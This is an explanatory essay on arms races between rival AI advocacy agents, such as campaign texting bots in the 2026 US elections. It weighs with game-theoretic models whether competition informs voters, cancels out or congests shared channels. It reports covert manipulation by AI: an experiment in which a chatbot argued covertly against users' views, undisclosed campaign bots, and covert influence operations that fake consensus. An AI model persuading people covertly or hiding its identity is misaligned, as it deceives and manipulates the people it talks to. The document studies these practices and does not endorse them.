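# Arms races between opposing AI advocacy agents and their effect on shared information

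## What opposing advocacy agents are and why they race

An advocacy agent is an AI system that pursues one side's persuasive goal over many messages or conversations with little human direction. A side is a group with a position to promote, such as a political campaign, a trade association or a government, together with the agents it runs. Opposing sides can run agents aimed at the same public, and each can keep adding more and better ones to get ahead. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call this pattern an arms race in their essay *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, February 2026), and they find it in academic publishing, the courts and hiring as well as in politics. People on neither side also have a stake in the race, because the agents use the same feeds, comment systems and inboxes as everyone else, and those may get worse whichever side wins.

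Campaigns and lobbies automated their messages well before AI advocacy agents existed. A scheduled bot posts prewritten text or fills in a template, and it doesn't answer replies. Such simple software can still flood a channel. When the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments online about internet regulation in 2017, broadband providers fraudulently orchestrated millions of comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old college student submitted millions in favour. Both used tools that Schneier and Sanders call primitive by today's standards.

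An AI-generated advert is finished when it goes out, whereas an advocacy agent composes its next message from what the person has just written. Deseret News (2026) followed one exchange of such adverts in the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, paid for a fabricated 40-second clip of his Republican primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. A small-print notice said that AI had generated it. Cornyn answered in March with an AI-generated video of Paxton that carried no notice. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to create hundreds of advert variants for its clients, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Greenwood (2026) argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, a trade-press column, that AI's real power lies more in responding to people than in producing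 more content.

A troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post and argue under false identities, can hold only as many conversations as it can pay people to have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply of human workers as a historical bottleneck on disinformation and scams, one that AI helps to remove. In its experiments, elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems averaged 294 words with a delay of less than a second. Some advocacy agents announce that they are software, while others work inside covert influence operations, hidden efforts to shape opinion that platforms and AI companies periodically expose and remove.

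Plenty of campaign AI falls outside the definition. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists use a platform called Aaru to poll simulated voters. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* describes an app that summarises doorstep conversations for canvassers from the Democratic group Swing Left. Neither tool talks to voters or tries to change anyone's mind.

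### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The clearest working example of an advocacy agent in 2026 was AI that could reply to voters by text on a campaign's behalf. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that political texting expanded in 2020, when candidates struggled to meet voters, and that campaigns kept using it because texts reach phones directly, without going through a platform's ranking algorithm.

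A campaign that hires Convos, a vendor founded in 2025, first gives the agent the candidate's biography, platform, policies and events. The campaign also chooses which voters to contact. Those voters receive a short "starter text", which Convos tells clients to keep to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes the agent sending this text, but Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that in almost all cases a human writes and sends it and the AI steps in once the recipient engages. The agent, rather than campaign staff, then writes the replies, which Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, promises within 30 seconds and in any language. The agent stops when a voter asks it to, and the campaign learns which questions and frustrations came up most often.

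The best publicly documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in the spring, some months before the midterms. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee, hired Convos to text on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to voters whom it had identified as undecided. The committee told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won by a wide margin, but this is no evidence that the agent moved votes, because the race was lopsided and about one recipient in a hundred replied. Taylor's campaign did not run the agent and said that it could not control what outside groups did.

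Vector Political, another vendor, gave Javaid similar figures of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in 2026 by July. Marty Santalucia, one of its partners, said that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those go on to ten or more texts. These rates are consistent with the totals if most replies are a word or two and only the longer exchanges count as conversations. He said some people talked to an agent for hours. These accounts come from companies with a product to sell, and their clients mostly prefer not to be named, so nobody has a firm count of how many campaigns took part. Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in its second. By July it was about halfway to that goal.

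Disclosure was mostly voluntary. The Wisconsin text accurately introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant", but a reader could miss that the assistant was there to help one candidate unless the rest of the message made that clear. Convos encourages clients to mention the AI in the starter text, and its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some recipients talk longer when they know. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has an interest in the claim. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks campaigns should reveal the bot immediately, but also that a disclaimer defeats the original purpose of this kind of texting, which was to connect people with each other.

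The law required less than some reporting suggested. Javaid wrote that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is narrower. It forbids using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence a vote. A clear disclosure removes liability, but the section doesn't require it in the first message. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a bill to amend the section stalled in committee in August 2025. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a disclaimer on political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human", but exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text, so it seems not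 to cover an agent that only sends texts. There was no federal disclosure rule.

### The space that both sides share

A shared information space is a channel that both sides and the public use, such as a feed, a forum, an inbox, or a comment docket (the file where a government agency collects the public's views on a proposed rule). Even one person's text inbox is shared, because both parties' campaigns, her friends, and her pharmacy all compete for the same few minutes of her attention. Each extra message uses up some of that limited attention, and economists call the resulting loss to others congestion.

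Campaigns were already sending too many political texts before AI agents arrived. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that, according to the data, texting worked until campaigns overused it. Apple now filters some solicitations out of the main inbox. Vendors offer conversational agents as a way to reach voters who have learned to ignore texts, but Alter doubts that rescuing channels people already hate is the best use of AI.

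The information commons is what the public gets from a shared space. Four yardsticks measure it:

- Accuracy: how much of what people come to believe there is true.
- Findability of genuine contributions: how easily a reader or an official can locate what real people wrote on their own behalf.
- Independence of voices: how closely the number of separate opinions that appear in the space matches the number of people who actually hold them.
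- Warranted trust: whether people believe reliable sources and doubt unreliable ones. A reader who believes everything fails this test, and so does one who believes nothing.

Shared information can get worse by one measure without getting worse by another. An agent that sends only true statements does not reduce accuracy, but it can still bury a thousand letters from actual residents. One operator with five hundred accounts can produce a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, without writing a single false sentence about the policy, and swarms of coordinated agents make this easier. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was on the other side of it. Her complaint is about trust, because the information might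 be correct and she would still have no good way to know.

### Why both sides deploy

By the summer of 2026, strategists in both parties, including some who had once been wary of AI, were rushing to adopt it, and those who held back "could fall far behind", according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026). The technology does not inherently favour one cause. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarised experiments in four countries in which chatbots moved voters in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive in text than expert humans, so a side that relies only on volunteers has reason to worry about a rival that uses AI.

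A simple game shows the effect of that worry. Two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each, such as an election win or a favourable rule. Each decides whether to deploy agents, at a cost of 20, without knowing the other's choice. If only one side deploys, it wins 80% of the time. If both or neither deploy, each wins half the time. A side's payoff is 100 times its chance of winning, minus whatever it spent. Each cell below lists side A's payoff first.

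| | B refrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| A deploys | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If B refrains, A gets 50 by refraining and 60 by deploying (80 minus 20). If B deploys, A gets 20 by refraining and 30 by deploying (50 minus 20). Deploying is better for A by 10 whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore deploy, and each ends with 30 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had refrained. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from 50 to 60 by deploying.

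In this invented example, with the odds unchanged, deploying an agent is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 30, because it raises a side's chance of winning by 30 points whatever the rival does. Above that cost, neither side deploys. Below it, the cheaper agents become, the less a truce saves and the more a side gains by breaking it. At a cost of 20, a truce saves each side 20, and breaking it gains 10. At a cost of 5, a truce saves each side only 5, and breaking it gains 25.

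Campaigns in 2026 fitted the lower right-hand cell only partly. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Axios reported in April, 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, against 49% of Democrats, and the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from ChatGPT and Claude. In Wisconsin the Democratic-aligned side deployed an agent, and neither Wisconsin Public Radio nor Deseret News reported one working for Taylor's opponent, so that race looks more like a case of one side deploying alone. There were still signs of pressure to join in. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself to CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict new data centres. He used AI chatbots to text voters anyway, after what he called probably the most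 complicated decision of his campaign. He said they helped people feel listened to, so fear of a rival is not the only motive. One Republican operative told Axios that agents which persuade voters by phone were coming soon.

The matrix gives a payoff for each side but none for the public, even though the agents use up voters' attention. The 20 that each side spends goes to vendors and, through them, to AI companies, which is why Schneier and Sanders say that "the house always wins" whichever side pulls ahead. Four views of the race differ mainly over what payoff to enter for the public, or over how to change the odds.

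On one view, people who hear both sides end up knowing more, because each side has a reason to supply facts that the other leaves out and to expose the other's errors. This view adds a receiver to the game, who reads the messages, learns from them and then makes a choice. The receiver's payoff is highest when both sides deploy agents.

A less alarming view is that the two sides' efforts cancel out. This view adds a measure of public belief, which the race leaves roughly unchanged, as the return to even odds in the lower right-hand cell would suggest. The loss is then the 40 that the two sides spent between them.

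Those who think that rivalry harms everyone also count harms to the public, such as congestion and lost trust, that grow with the total number of messages, whoever sent them. These harms don't depend on which side wins, and neither side has a reason to consider them when it decides whether to deploy an agent.

The remaining view, that one side gains a lasting advantage, assumes that one side has better agents. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI systems. Suppose the better-equipped side wins 70% of the time when both deploy. The weaker side then gets 10 if it deploys (30 minus 20) and 20 if it stays out, so it does better to stay out, and only the stronger side deploys agents.

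## The case that rival advocates inform the public

The idea that beliefs converge on the truth when people hear and defend more points of view has long been prominent in legal argument, as Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) note in an essay on competition among news firms. Game theorists have since worked out when the idea holds.

The simplest result comes from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986). In their model, informed senders try to influence a receiver's choice. They can withhold information but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever they disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the finding that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants the receiver to know it.

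Suppose a proposed rule will cost firms between $0 and $100 million a year. A trade association and a consumer group both know the exact figure and can prove it. The association wants the official in charge to think the cost is high, and the consumer group wants her to think it is low. If neither discloses anything, she guesses $50 million. If the true figure is $70 million, the association gains by proving it, and if it is $30 million, the consumer group does. Partial disclosure also prompts a response. If the true figure is $70 million and the association proves only that the cost exceeds $60 million, the official guesses about $80 million, and the consumer group gains by proving the true figure. One side gains by correcting the official whenever her guess is wrong, so she ends up learning the exact figure.

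A very suspicious official could get the same answer from the association alone by assuming the worst about anything it left out. To do that, she would need a good idea of what the association could have told her. Most members of the public don't have that knowledge, but they need it less when a rival also takes part.

### Why two advocates can beat one neutral investigator

Real advocates seldom know the whole truth. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute herself with one who listens to two opposed parties, each of whom has imperfect evidence and can conceal it. Shin assumed that the investigating arbitrator saw all of her own evidence and was, on average, as well informed as the parties, but still found that listening to the parties was strictly better.

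The advantage comes from the burden of proof. An arbitrator who knows that one party would probably have the relevant documents, if they existed, can rule against it when it fails to produce them, so she learns from missing evidence too. In a 1996 working paper, Shin adds that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own information does not. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reached a less favourable result with costly evidence. In their model, the adversarial court decides by the difference between each party's most favourable evidence, the neutral investigator averages a whole sample, and neither procedure dominates.

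*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks whom a decision-maker should hire to look for evidence when the search takes effort she cannot observe and she can tie pay only to her final decision. A planner might approve a project if she sees only evidence for it, reject it if she sees only evidence against it, and postpone if she sees both or neither. She would then postpone whether a neutral investigator found strong evidence on both sides or did no work at all, so she could not use a bonus tied to her decision to reward the first without also rewarding the second. If she instead hires one person who earns a bonus for approval and another who earns one for rejection, each has a reason to search. Dewatripont and Tirole found that two such advocates either produce more information than a single unbiased agent or cost less to employ.

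Political campaigns are already rewarded this way. They win or lose on the voters' decision, so nobody needs to pay them to look for a rival's mistakes. Inexpensive research by AI agents would let each side look harder.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) goes further, claiming that the only arrangement that is efficient, collusion-proof and minimal is one in which a decision-maker consults agents with opposed interests in public, one after another. Comment dockets and open forums come fairly close to this, but text messages to individual voters do not, because rivals cannot answer messages they never see.

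### When rivalry suppresses information

Competition does not always bring facts out. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works well for any given patient with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half of patients buy whichever drug seems more likely to work for them. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of working exceeds one half. Each company can either run a test that shows every patient whether its drug will work for them, or reveal nothing. A company's payoff is the share of patients who buy its drug. Each cell lists Firm 1's payoff first.

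| | Firm 2 hides | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 hides | .25, .25 | .40, .20 |
| Firm 1 reveals | .20, .40 | .34, .34 |

If both firms hide, the cautious patients buy nothing and the others split evenly, so each firm gets .25. If only Firm 2 reveals, the fifth of patients who learn that its drug works for them buy it. Half of the remaining four-fifths always buy something, so they go to Firm 1, which gets .40. If both reveal, 36% of the cautious patients find at least one drug that works for them, and total sales rise to .68.

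Hiding is better for Firm 1 whatever Firm 2 does (.25 against .20, or .40 against .34), and the same is true for Firm 2. Both therefore hide, and patients learn nothing. If the firms had colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would have revealed, so rivalry here leaves patients worse informed than collusion would.

If each firm can also test the other's drug, silence is no longer an equilibrium, because Firm 1 can raise its share from .25 to .40 by publishing a test of Firm 2's drug. Firm 2's share falls to .20, but it can raise it to .34 by publishing a test of Firm 1's drug. Full revelation is an equilibrium because, once both results are public, neither firm gains by withdrawing the test it ran. If Firm 1 did so, patients would no longer learn about Firm 2's drug, and Firm 1's share would fall from .34 to .20.

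In political campaigns, this argument is a defence of opposition research. A candidate who can talk only about herself may prefer to stay vague, but if she can look into her opponent's record, she has a reason to publish it. An agent that can cheaply search voting records, court filings and budgets gives more candidates that ability.

The theorem generalises the example. A "signal" is any test or disclosure whose result the receiver sees, and one outcome is more informative than another if it leaves the receiver better placed for any decision she might face. Competition can never reveal less than collusion, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender can add a signal to what the others reveal and so reach, alone, any more informative outcome that the senders could have produced together. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such an environment Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David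 Blackwell.

Let ⟨P⟩ be the distribution of beliefs that a set of signals P produces in the receiver. Let π be a list of signals from all senders, and π₋ᵢ a list from everyone except sender i. The environment is Blackwell-connected if, for every sender i and every π and π₋ᵢ such that ⟨π⟩ is at least as informative as ⟨π₋ᵢ⟩, sender i has some signal πᵢ for which ⟨π₋ᵢ ∪ πᵢ⟩ = ⟨π⟩. The list π₋ᵢ need not come from π, so the condition must hold even when the other senders' signals differ from those in π.

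The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. Collusion maximises the senders' total payoff, so at least one sender must prefer the collusive outcome. In a Blackwell-connected environment, she could bring it about alone by adding the missing information. She would do so, which means the supposed equilibrium was not an equilibrium. When the environment is not Blackwell-connected, Gentzkow and Kamenica can always construct preferences under which collusion reveals more, because one sender wants an outcome she cannot reach alone and the others don't care enough to help.

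"Never less informative" still allows rivals and colluders to reveal different things, with neither set of facts containing the other, and a particular receiver might need the facts that only the colluders would reveal. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) let senders choose any test and found that adding senders, or making their interests less aligned, also never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative.

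The condition fails whenever one side can produce information that its rival cannot. A chemical company has internal safety data that no campaign group can generate, however good its agents are. Limits on what each side can find out can also leave the public less informed. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a firm that sells genetically modified food wants the public to have evidence about its safety, and a competitor that sells conventional food does not. If each can produce only so much evidence, the first firm supplies all it can and the second supplies none, although their joint profits would be highest if both investigated fully.

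Haste can have a similar effect. Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe two news firms that can either publish at once from public information or check first. Delaying to check shows readers how good a firm's reporters are, which makes most firms look worse. Unless the firms care enough about the accuracy of what the public learns, each does best to publish at once whatever the other does, so readers get the less accurate report from both. Vendors that promise voters a reply within 30 seconds are under similar pressure, though a system that can check a source in seconds loses less accuracy by replying quickly.

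### A laboratory test

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested whether people behave as these models predict. They recruited 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, put 92 in games with one sender and 105 in games with two, and had them play 30 paid rounds. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. In the one-sender game, the sender earned money only if the receiver guessed red.

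The sender couldn't see the ball or lie about it, but he could choose which detector would report on it. A perfect detector always reported the right colour, a biased one reported every red ball and a fifth of the blue balls as red, and a third option gave no signal. The receiver saw both the choice of detector and the signal. A lone sender does best with the biased detector. It reports "red" 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the perfect detector, and the receiver should still believe it, because a ball it reports as red is red with probability 0.68.

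The two-sender game added an advocate for blue, who moved after red's advocate. He saw the detector red's advocate had chosen and the signal it gave, and could respond with a detector biased towards blue. If red's biased detector signals "red" and blue's signals "blue", the receiver should guess blue, because most of the balls are blue. Red's advocate therefore expects to lose many of the rounds in which he picks a biased detector, and in equilibrium he always picks the perfect one.

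Rivalry helped, though less than the theory predicts. Wu and Ye found that a receiver who made the best use of the signals would guess correctly 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. Receivers' actual accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. But red's advocate still chose the biased detector 48% of the time, down from 66% for a lone sender, and the perfect detector only 34% of the time, up from 25%.

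Most of the gain came from adding a second source rather than from better behaviour by the first. Someone who saw only the signals from red's advocate could have guessed correctly about 90% of the time, barely above the 88% for a lone sender, so Wu and Ye credit blue's advocate with 73% of the improvement. Some players in the more complicated game seem not to have understood it and often sent no signal. With those players excluded, the second source and the first one's better behaviour contributed about equally.

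Red's advocates had little reason to give up the biased detector, because they earned about as much from it as from the perfect one. Blue's advocates did not always choose the most effective response to a biased signal, and receivers who faced conflicting biased signals made the best guess only 77% of the time overall and 69% of the time in the last ten rounds. Rivalry disciplines an advocate only if the rival responds well and the audience understands the response. AI agents might respond better than the students did, but humans would still have to interpret their messages.

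The experiment's conditions favoured the optimistic view, since nobody could lie, each receiver had at most two signals to consider, and everyone could see how each signal had been produced. Wu and Ye also cite an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues (2019) on advice from legislative committees. More committees did not produce significantly more information, and Battaglini and colleagues explained that the extra material tended to confuse the legislature.

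### Competing AI systems with biased aims

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to conversations with AI. A user consults several AI systems, none of which shares her aims exactly. Each developer fixes in advance how its system will converse, as happens when a company trains and releases a model, and the user then makes the best use she can of the systems available. Collina and colleagues ask when she does as well as she would with a single system that shared her aims exactly.

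Their condition concerns the mix of providers. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff when she takes action a and the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff to provider i. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' aims must come within ε of the user's own, though no single provider's aims need to be close. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system favors better treatments, other things being equal, but also favors its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company takes part, these biases cancel, and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

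When the condition holds, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would have given her. This is true if such a system could have taught her the best action. It is also true without that assumption if she compares the systems in advance and commits to the one that serves her best. The proof resembles Gentzkow and Kamenica's. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the conversation that would be best for the user, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. That average is nearly the user's own payoff, so she would gain little from the switch.

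Collina and colleagues tested whether such weights exist by having a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, first under a baseline prompt that stood in for the user, then under 100 rewordings of it that stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single system. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single system on the films, so the weights matter, although the user doesn't need to know them. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did.

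They then simulated the version in which the user picks one system, using up to six AI systems and small payoff tables. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second system helped significantly.

Election campaigns fit the condition badly. In the drug example, the sponsored systems care somewhat about treating the patient well. Suppose instead that each of two campaigns wants only to win, and gets 1 if the voter chooses its candidate and 0 otherwise, whatever the facts. Any weighted average of these payoffs depends on the voter's choice but not on which candidate would be better for her. If a good choice is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0, the average must differ from her payoff by at least a half in some state. With ε at one half, the guarantee is only that she does no more than 1 worse than the ideal, which is always true. She may still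 learn a lot, since Wu and Ye's senders were also pure partisans, but then the argument has to rest on evidence she can check. Sides that care about the substance of a policy as well as about winning come closer to the condition.

For rivalry to inform the public, each provider must also take the others into account. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence attorney in a case where the prior probability of guilt is two-thirds. Their combined aims match hers exactly. But if each acts as though he were her only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence attorney presents evidence that clears every innocent defendant along with half of the guilty ones. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3 instead of 2. Two campaign agents could fail in the same way if they text the same voter and neither knows what the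 other has told her.

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. In their model, the user draws correct conclusions from everything she learns. She can represent a population only if all its members want the same thing, and voters want different things.

### Assumptions that advocacy agents strain

The first result in this line of work depends on the receiver being able to check claims. Vaccari (2023) studies two opposed, equally informed senders and notes that the receiver can always make the right choice when senders have too much to lose by misreporting, but that in many situations they do not. Rivals may still inform the receiver when they can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by Marco Battaglini (2002) that two senders can reveal everything when the question has several dimensions. *Communication with Multiple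 Senders* (2025), however, presents a model in which the receiver cannot fully learn the truth, no matter how many senders write to her. An AI advocate fits the optimistic models to the extent that it links to evidence such as a budget document or a court record. But it can also invent a plausible statistic for a voter with half a minute to spare, and experiments are needed to show whether competition makes this tactic more or less successful.

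Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that everyone can see every signal and that senders move at the same time. When senders take turns, one may withhold a fact she wants people to know, because publishing it would provoke her rival into revealing something worse for her. Two campaigns that each hold damaging material about the other could both stay silent for this reason. That silence would be harder to maintain where outside groups run agents that no campaign controls, as in Wisconsin.

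Signals in their model cost nothing. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, extra senders can leave the receiver worse off, because a sender who expects others' information to correct the receiver's beliefs gains less from paying to correct them herself. AI makes research and writing cheaper, which brings the world closer to the costless case and strengthens the optimists' case on this point.

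Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume, as they state openly, that no sender can "drown out" the information others provide by sending many useless messages. Their receiver processes every message without effort, so an extra message can never leave her knowing less, and the most harm a sender can do is to provide no information. Messages that take little effort to produce undermine this assumption, because a person with an inbox, or an official with a docket and a deadline, reads only part of what arrives. A side that has no answer to its rival's evidence can have its agents produce thousands of pages with little information, which may keep the receiver from ever reaching that evidence.

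## The case that opposing campaigns cancel out

Two equally good advocates who reach the same people may leave opinion roughly where it was. One agent gives a voter good reasons to support a new bus lane, its rival gives her equally good reasons to oppose it, and she stays undecided. On this view, the race wastes both sides' money but does little other damage.

### The Tullock contest

Economists model this kind of waste as a contest, a game in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rival's. The standard version comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying for government favours. Suppose that winning is worth V to each side and that each message costs c. Side 1 sends x₁ messages, side 2 sends x₂, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Side 1's expected payoff is

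V × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c × x₁.

Each extra message costs c and adds a little to side 1's chance of winning. Side 1 does best to stop when the next message would add exactly c in value, which happens when

V × x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c.

Side 2's condition has x₁ in the numerator instead of x₂, so both conditions can hold only if the two sides send the same number of messages. If that number is x, the condition becomes V/(4x) = c. Each side therefore sends V/(4c) messages, spends V/4 on them, and wins half the time.

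If the prize is worth $1,000,000 and a message costs $1, each side sends 250,000 messages and spends $250,000. If one side doubled its messages, its chance of winning would rise from one-half to two-thirds, but it would spend another $250,000 for a gain worth about $167,000. If a message costs one cent instead, each side sends 25 million. Spending and odds stay the same, but readers face 50 million messages instead of 500,000.

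In the earlier game, where each side could only deploy agents or refrain, cheaper agents made the race less expensive. Here they don't, because each side sends more messages when the price falls. A truce would save each side $250,000 at either price, but it would be fragile, because if one side sends nothing, its rival can win the whole prize with a single message.

The two sides may also have different costs per message, c₁ and c₂. Dividing one side's condition by the other's gives x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, so side 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Both sides still spend the same amount, but the side with the lower cost sends more messages. The prize in the table is still $1,000,000.

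| Cost per message (side 1, side 2) | Messages sent (side 1, side 2) | Spending by each side | Side 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 250,000, 250,000 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 1¢, 1¢ | 25 million, 25 million | $250,000 | 50% |
| 50¢, $1 | 444,444, 222,222 | $222,222 | 67% |
| 0.5¢, 1¢ | 44.4 million, 22.2 million | $222,222 | 67% |

The odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' costs, so they don't change if both sides get the same proportional price cut. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines contests in which the players also differ in how much they value the prize. In the simple model with equal costs, a side with twice as much to gain wins two-thirds of the time. The campaigns therefore cancel out only if the two sides have equal stakes and evenly matched agents.

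Evenly matched sides together spend half the value of the prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, covers applications to monopoly and regulation in which the contest produces nothing valuable for society. The loss to society is the staff time and computing power that could have gone to other uses, which is less than the full $500,000 because some of that money becomes vendors' profit.

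These results assume that the prize is fixed and that volume decides who wins it. The prize might shrink if the fight annoyed voters whom the winner will need later. The results also assume a fixed number of contests. Suppose a local dispute is worth $20,000 to each side and a campaign costs $15,000 to set up. If neither side campaigns and the odds are even, each can expect $10,000. Campaigning unopposed would leave a side with only about $5,000, so neither would start. If an agent cuts the set-up cost to $100, both sides campaign, and each spends another $5,000 on messages. Cheap agents could therefore increase total waste by making small disputes worth fighting, even if they don't increase spending on large ones.

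Real contestants may not spend what the formula predicts. Dickson notes that participants in laboratory contests routinely spend more than the equilibrium amount, and explains that people care more about each dollar when the stakes are small than when they are large, so they overspend on small prizes and underspend on large ones. Election campaigns also compete in many places at once. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models this as a set of Tullock contests between two players with different costs.

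### Whether volume decides the winner

A more general version of the model raises each side's number of messages to a power r before calculating the shares. When r is low, sending more messages does little for a side's chances. If r is at most 2, evenly matched sides each spend rV/4, so at r = ½ each would spend $125,000 in the example. The cost per message still doesn't affect spending.

When measuring the volume of AI persuasion, it matters a great deal whether one counts all chatbot use or only conversations about the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform. For the next eight weeks, some used an ordinary chatbot, while the others used one instructed to argue covertly against their position on universal basic income whenever it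 could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about basic income moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. Chatbots persuaded people well once a conversation turned to basic income, but conversations rarely did so naturally.

A campaign's agent can raise its subject openly, but it still needs people to reply, and in Wisconsin only about one recipient in a hundred did. The x in the model may therefore fit conversations better than messages. If so, making messages a hundred times cheaper won't produce a hundred times as much persuasion, because people's willingness to talk is limited.

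Saying more within a conversation seems to make a speaker more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was 4.1 percentage points more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. When they limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage disappeared. But practice had also led the debaters to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, without making them significantly more persuasive.

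Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress one consideration over others. In a debate about urban growth, for example, one side might stress open countryside and the other the price of housing. Chong and Druckman tested adults and college students on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and found that a frame's effect depended more on its strength than on how often people encountered it. A side with a weak argument may therefore be unable to catch up by having its agents repeat it.

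### People who hear both sides

Chong and Druckman also found that competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it. Their follow-up, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), comes closer to the cancelling view. Competing messages neutralised each other when people received them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated the messages carefully as they arrived instead gave more weight to the first one.

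In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) used real votes to test the effects of television advertising. US presidential campaigns buy advertising time for whole media markets, so people in neighbouring counties can see different numbers of adverts for reasons that have little to do with the counties themselves. Fayette and Shelby, for example, are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with about 22,000 people each, but they belong to different markets. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared many such pairs in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections, using viewing data to estimate how many adverts people had seen.

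They found that when the average person saw about 22 more adverts for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point towards the candidate with more adverts. This is consistent with equal campaigns offsetting each other, but it also explains why either campaign would risk losing vote share if it stopped advertising.

In the Tullock model, each extra message from a side is worth less than the one before, but Spenkuch and Toniatti found suggestive evidence that each extra advert had about the same effect. If AI messages also had a constant effect, both sides would send as many as they could afford once a message cost less than that effect was worth. They would still finish level, but each side's spending would no longer stay at a quarter of the prize.

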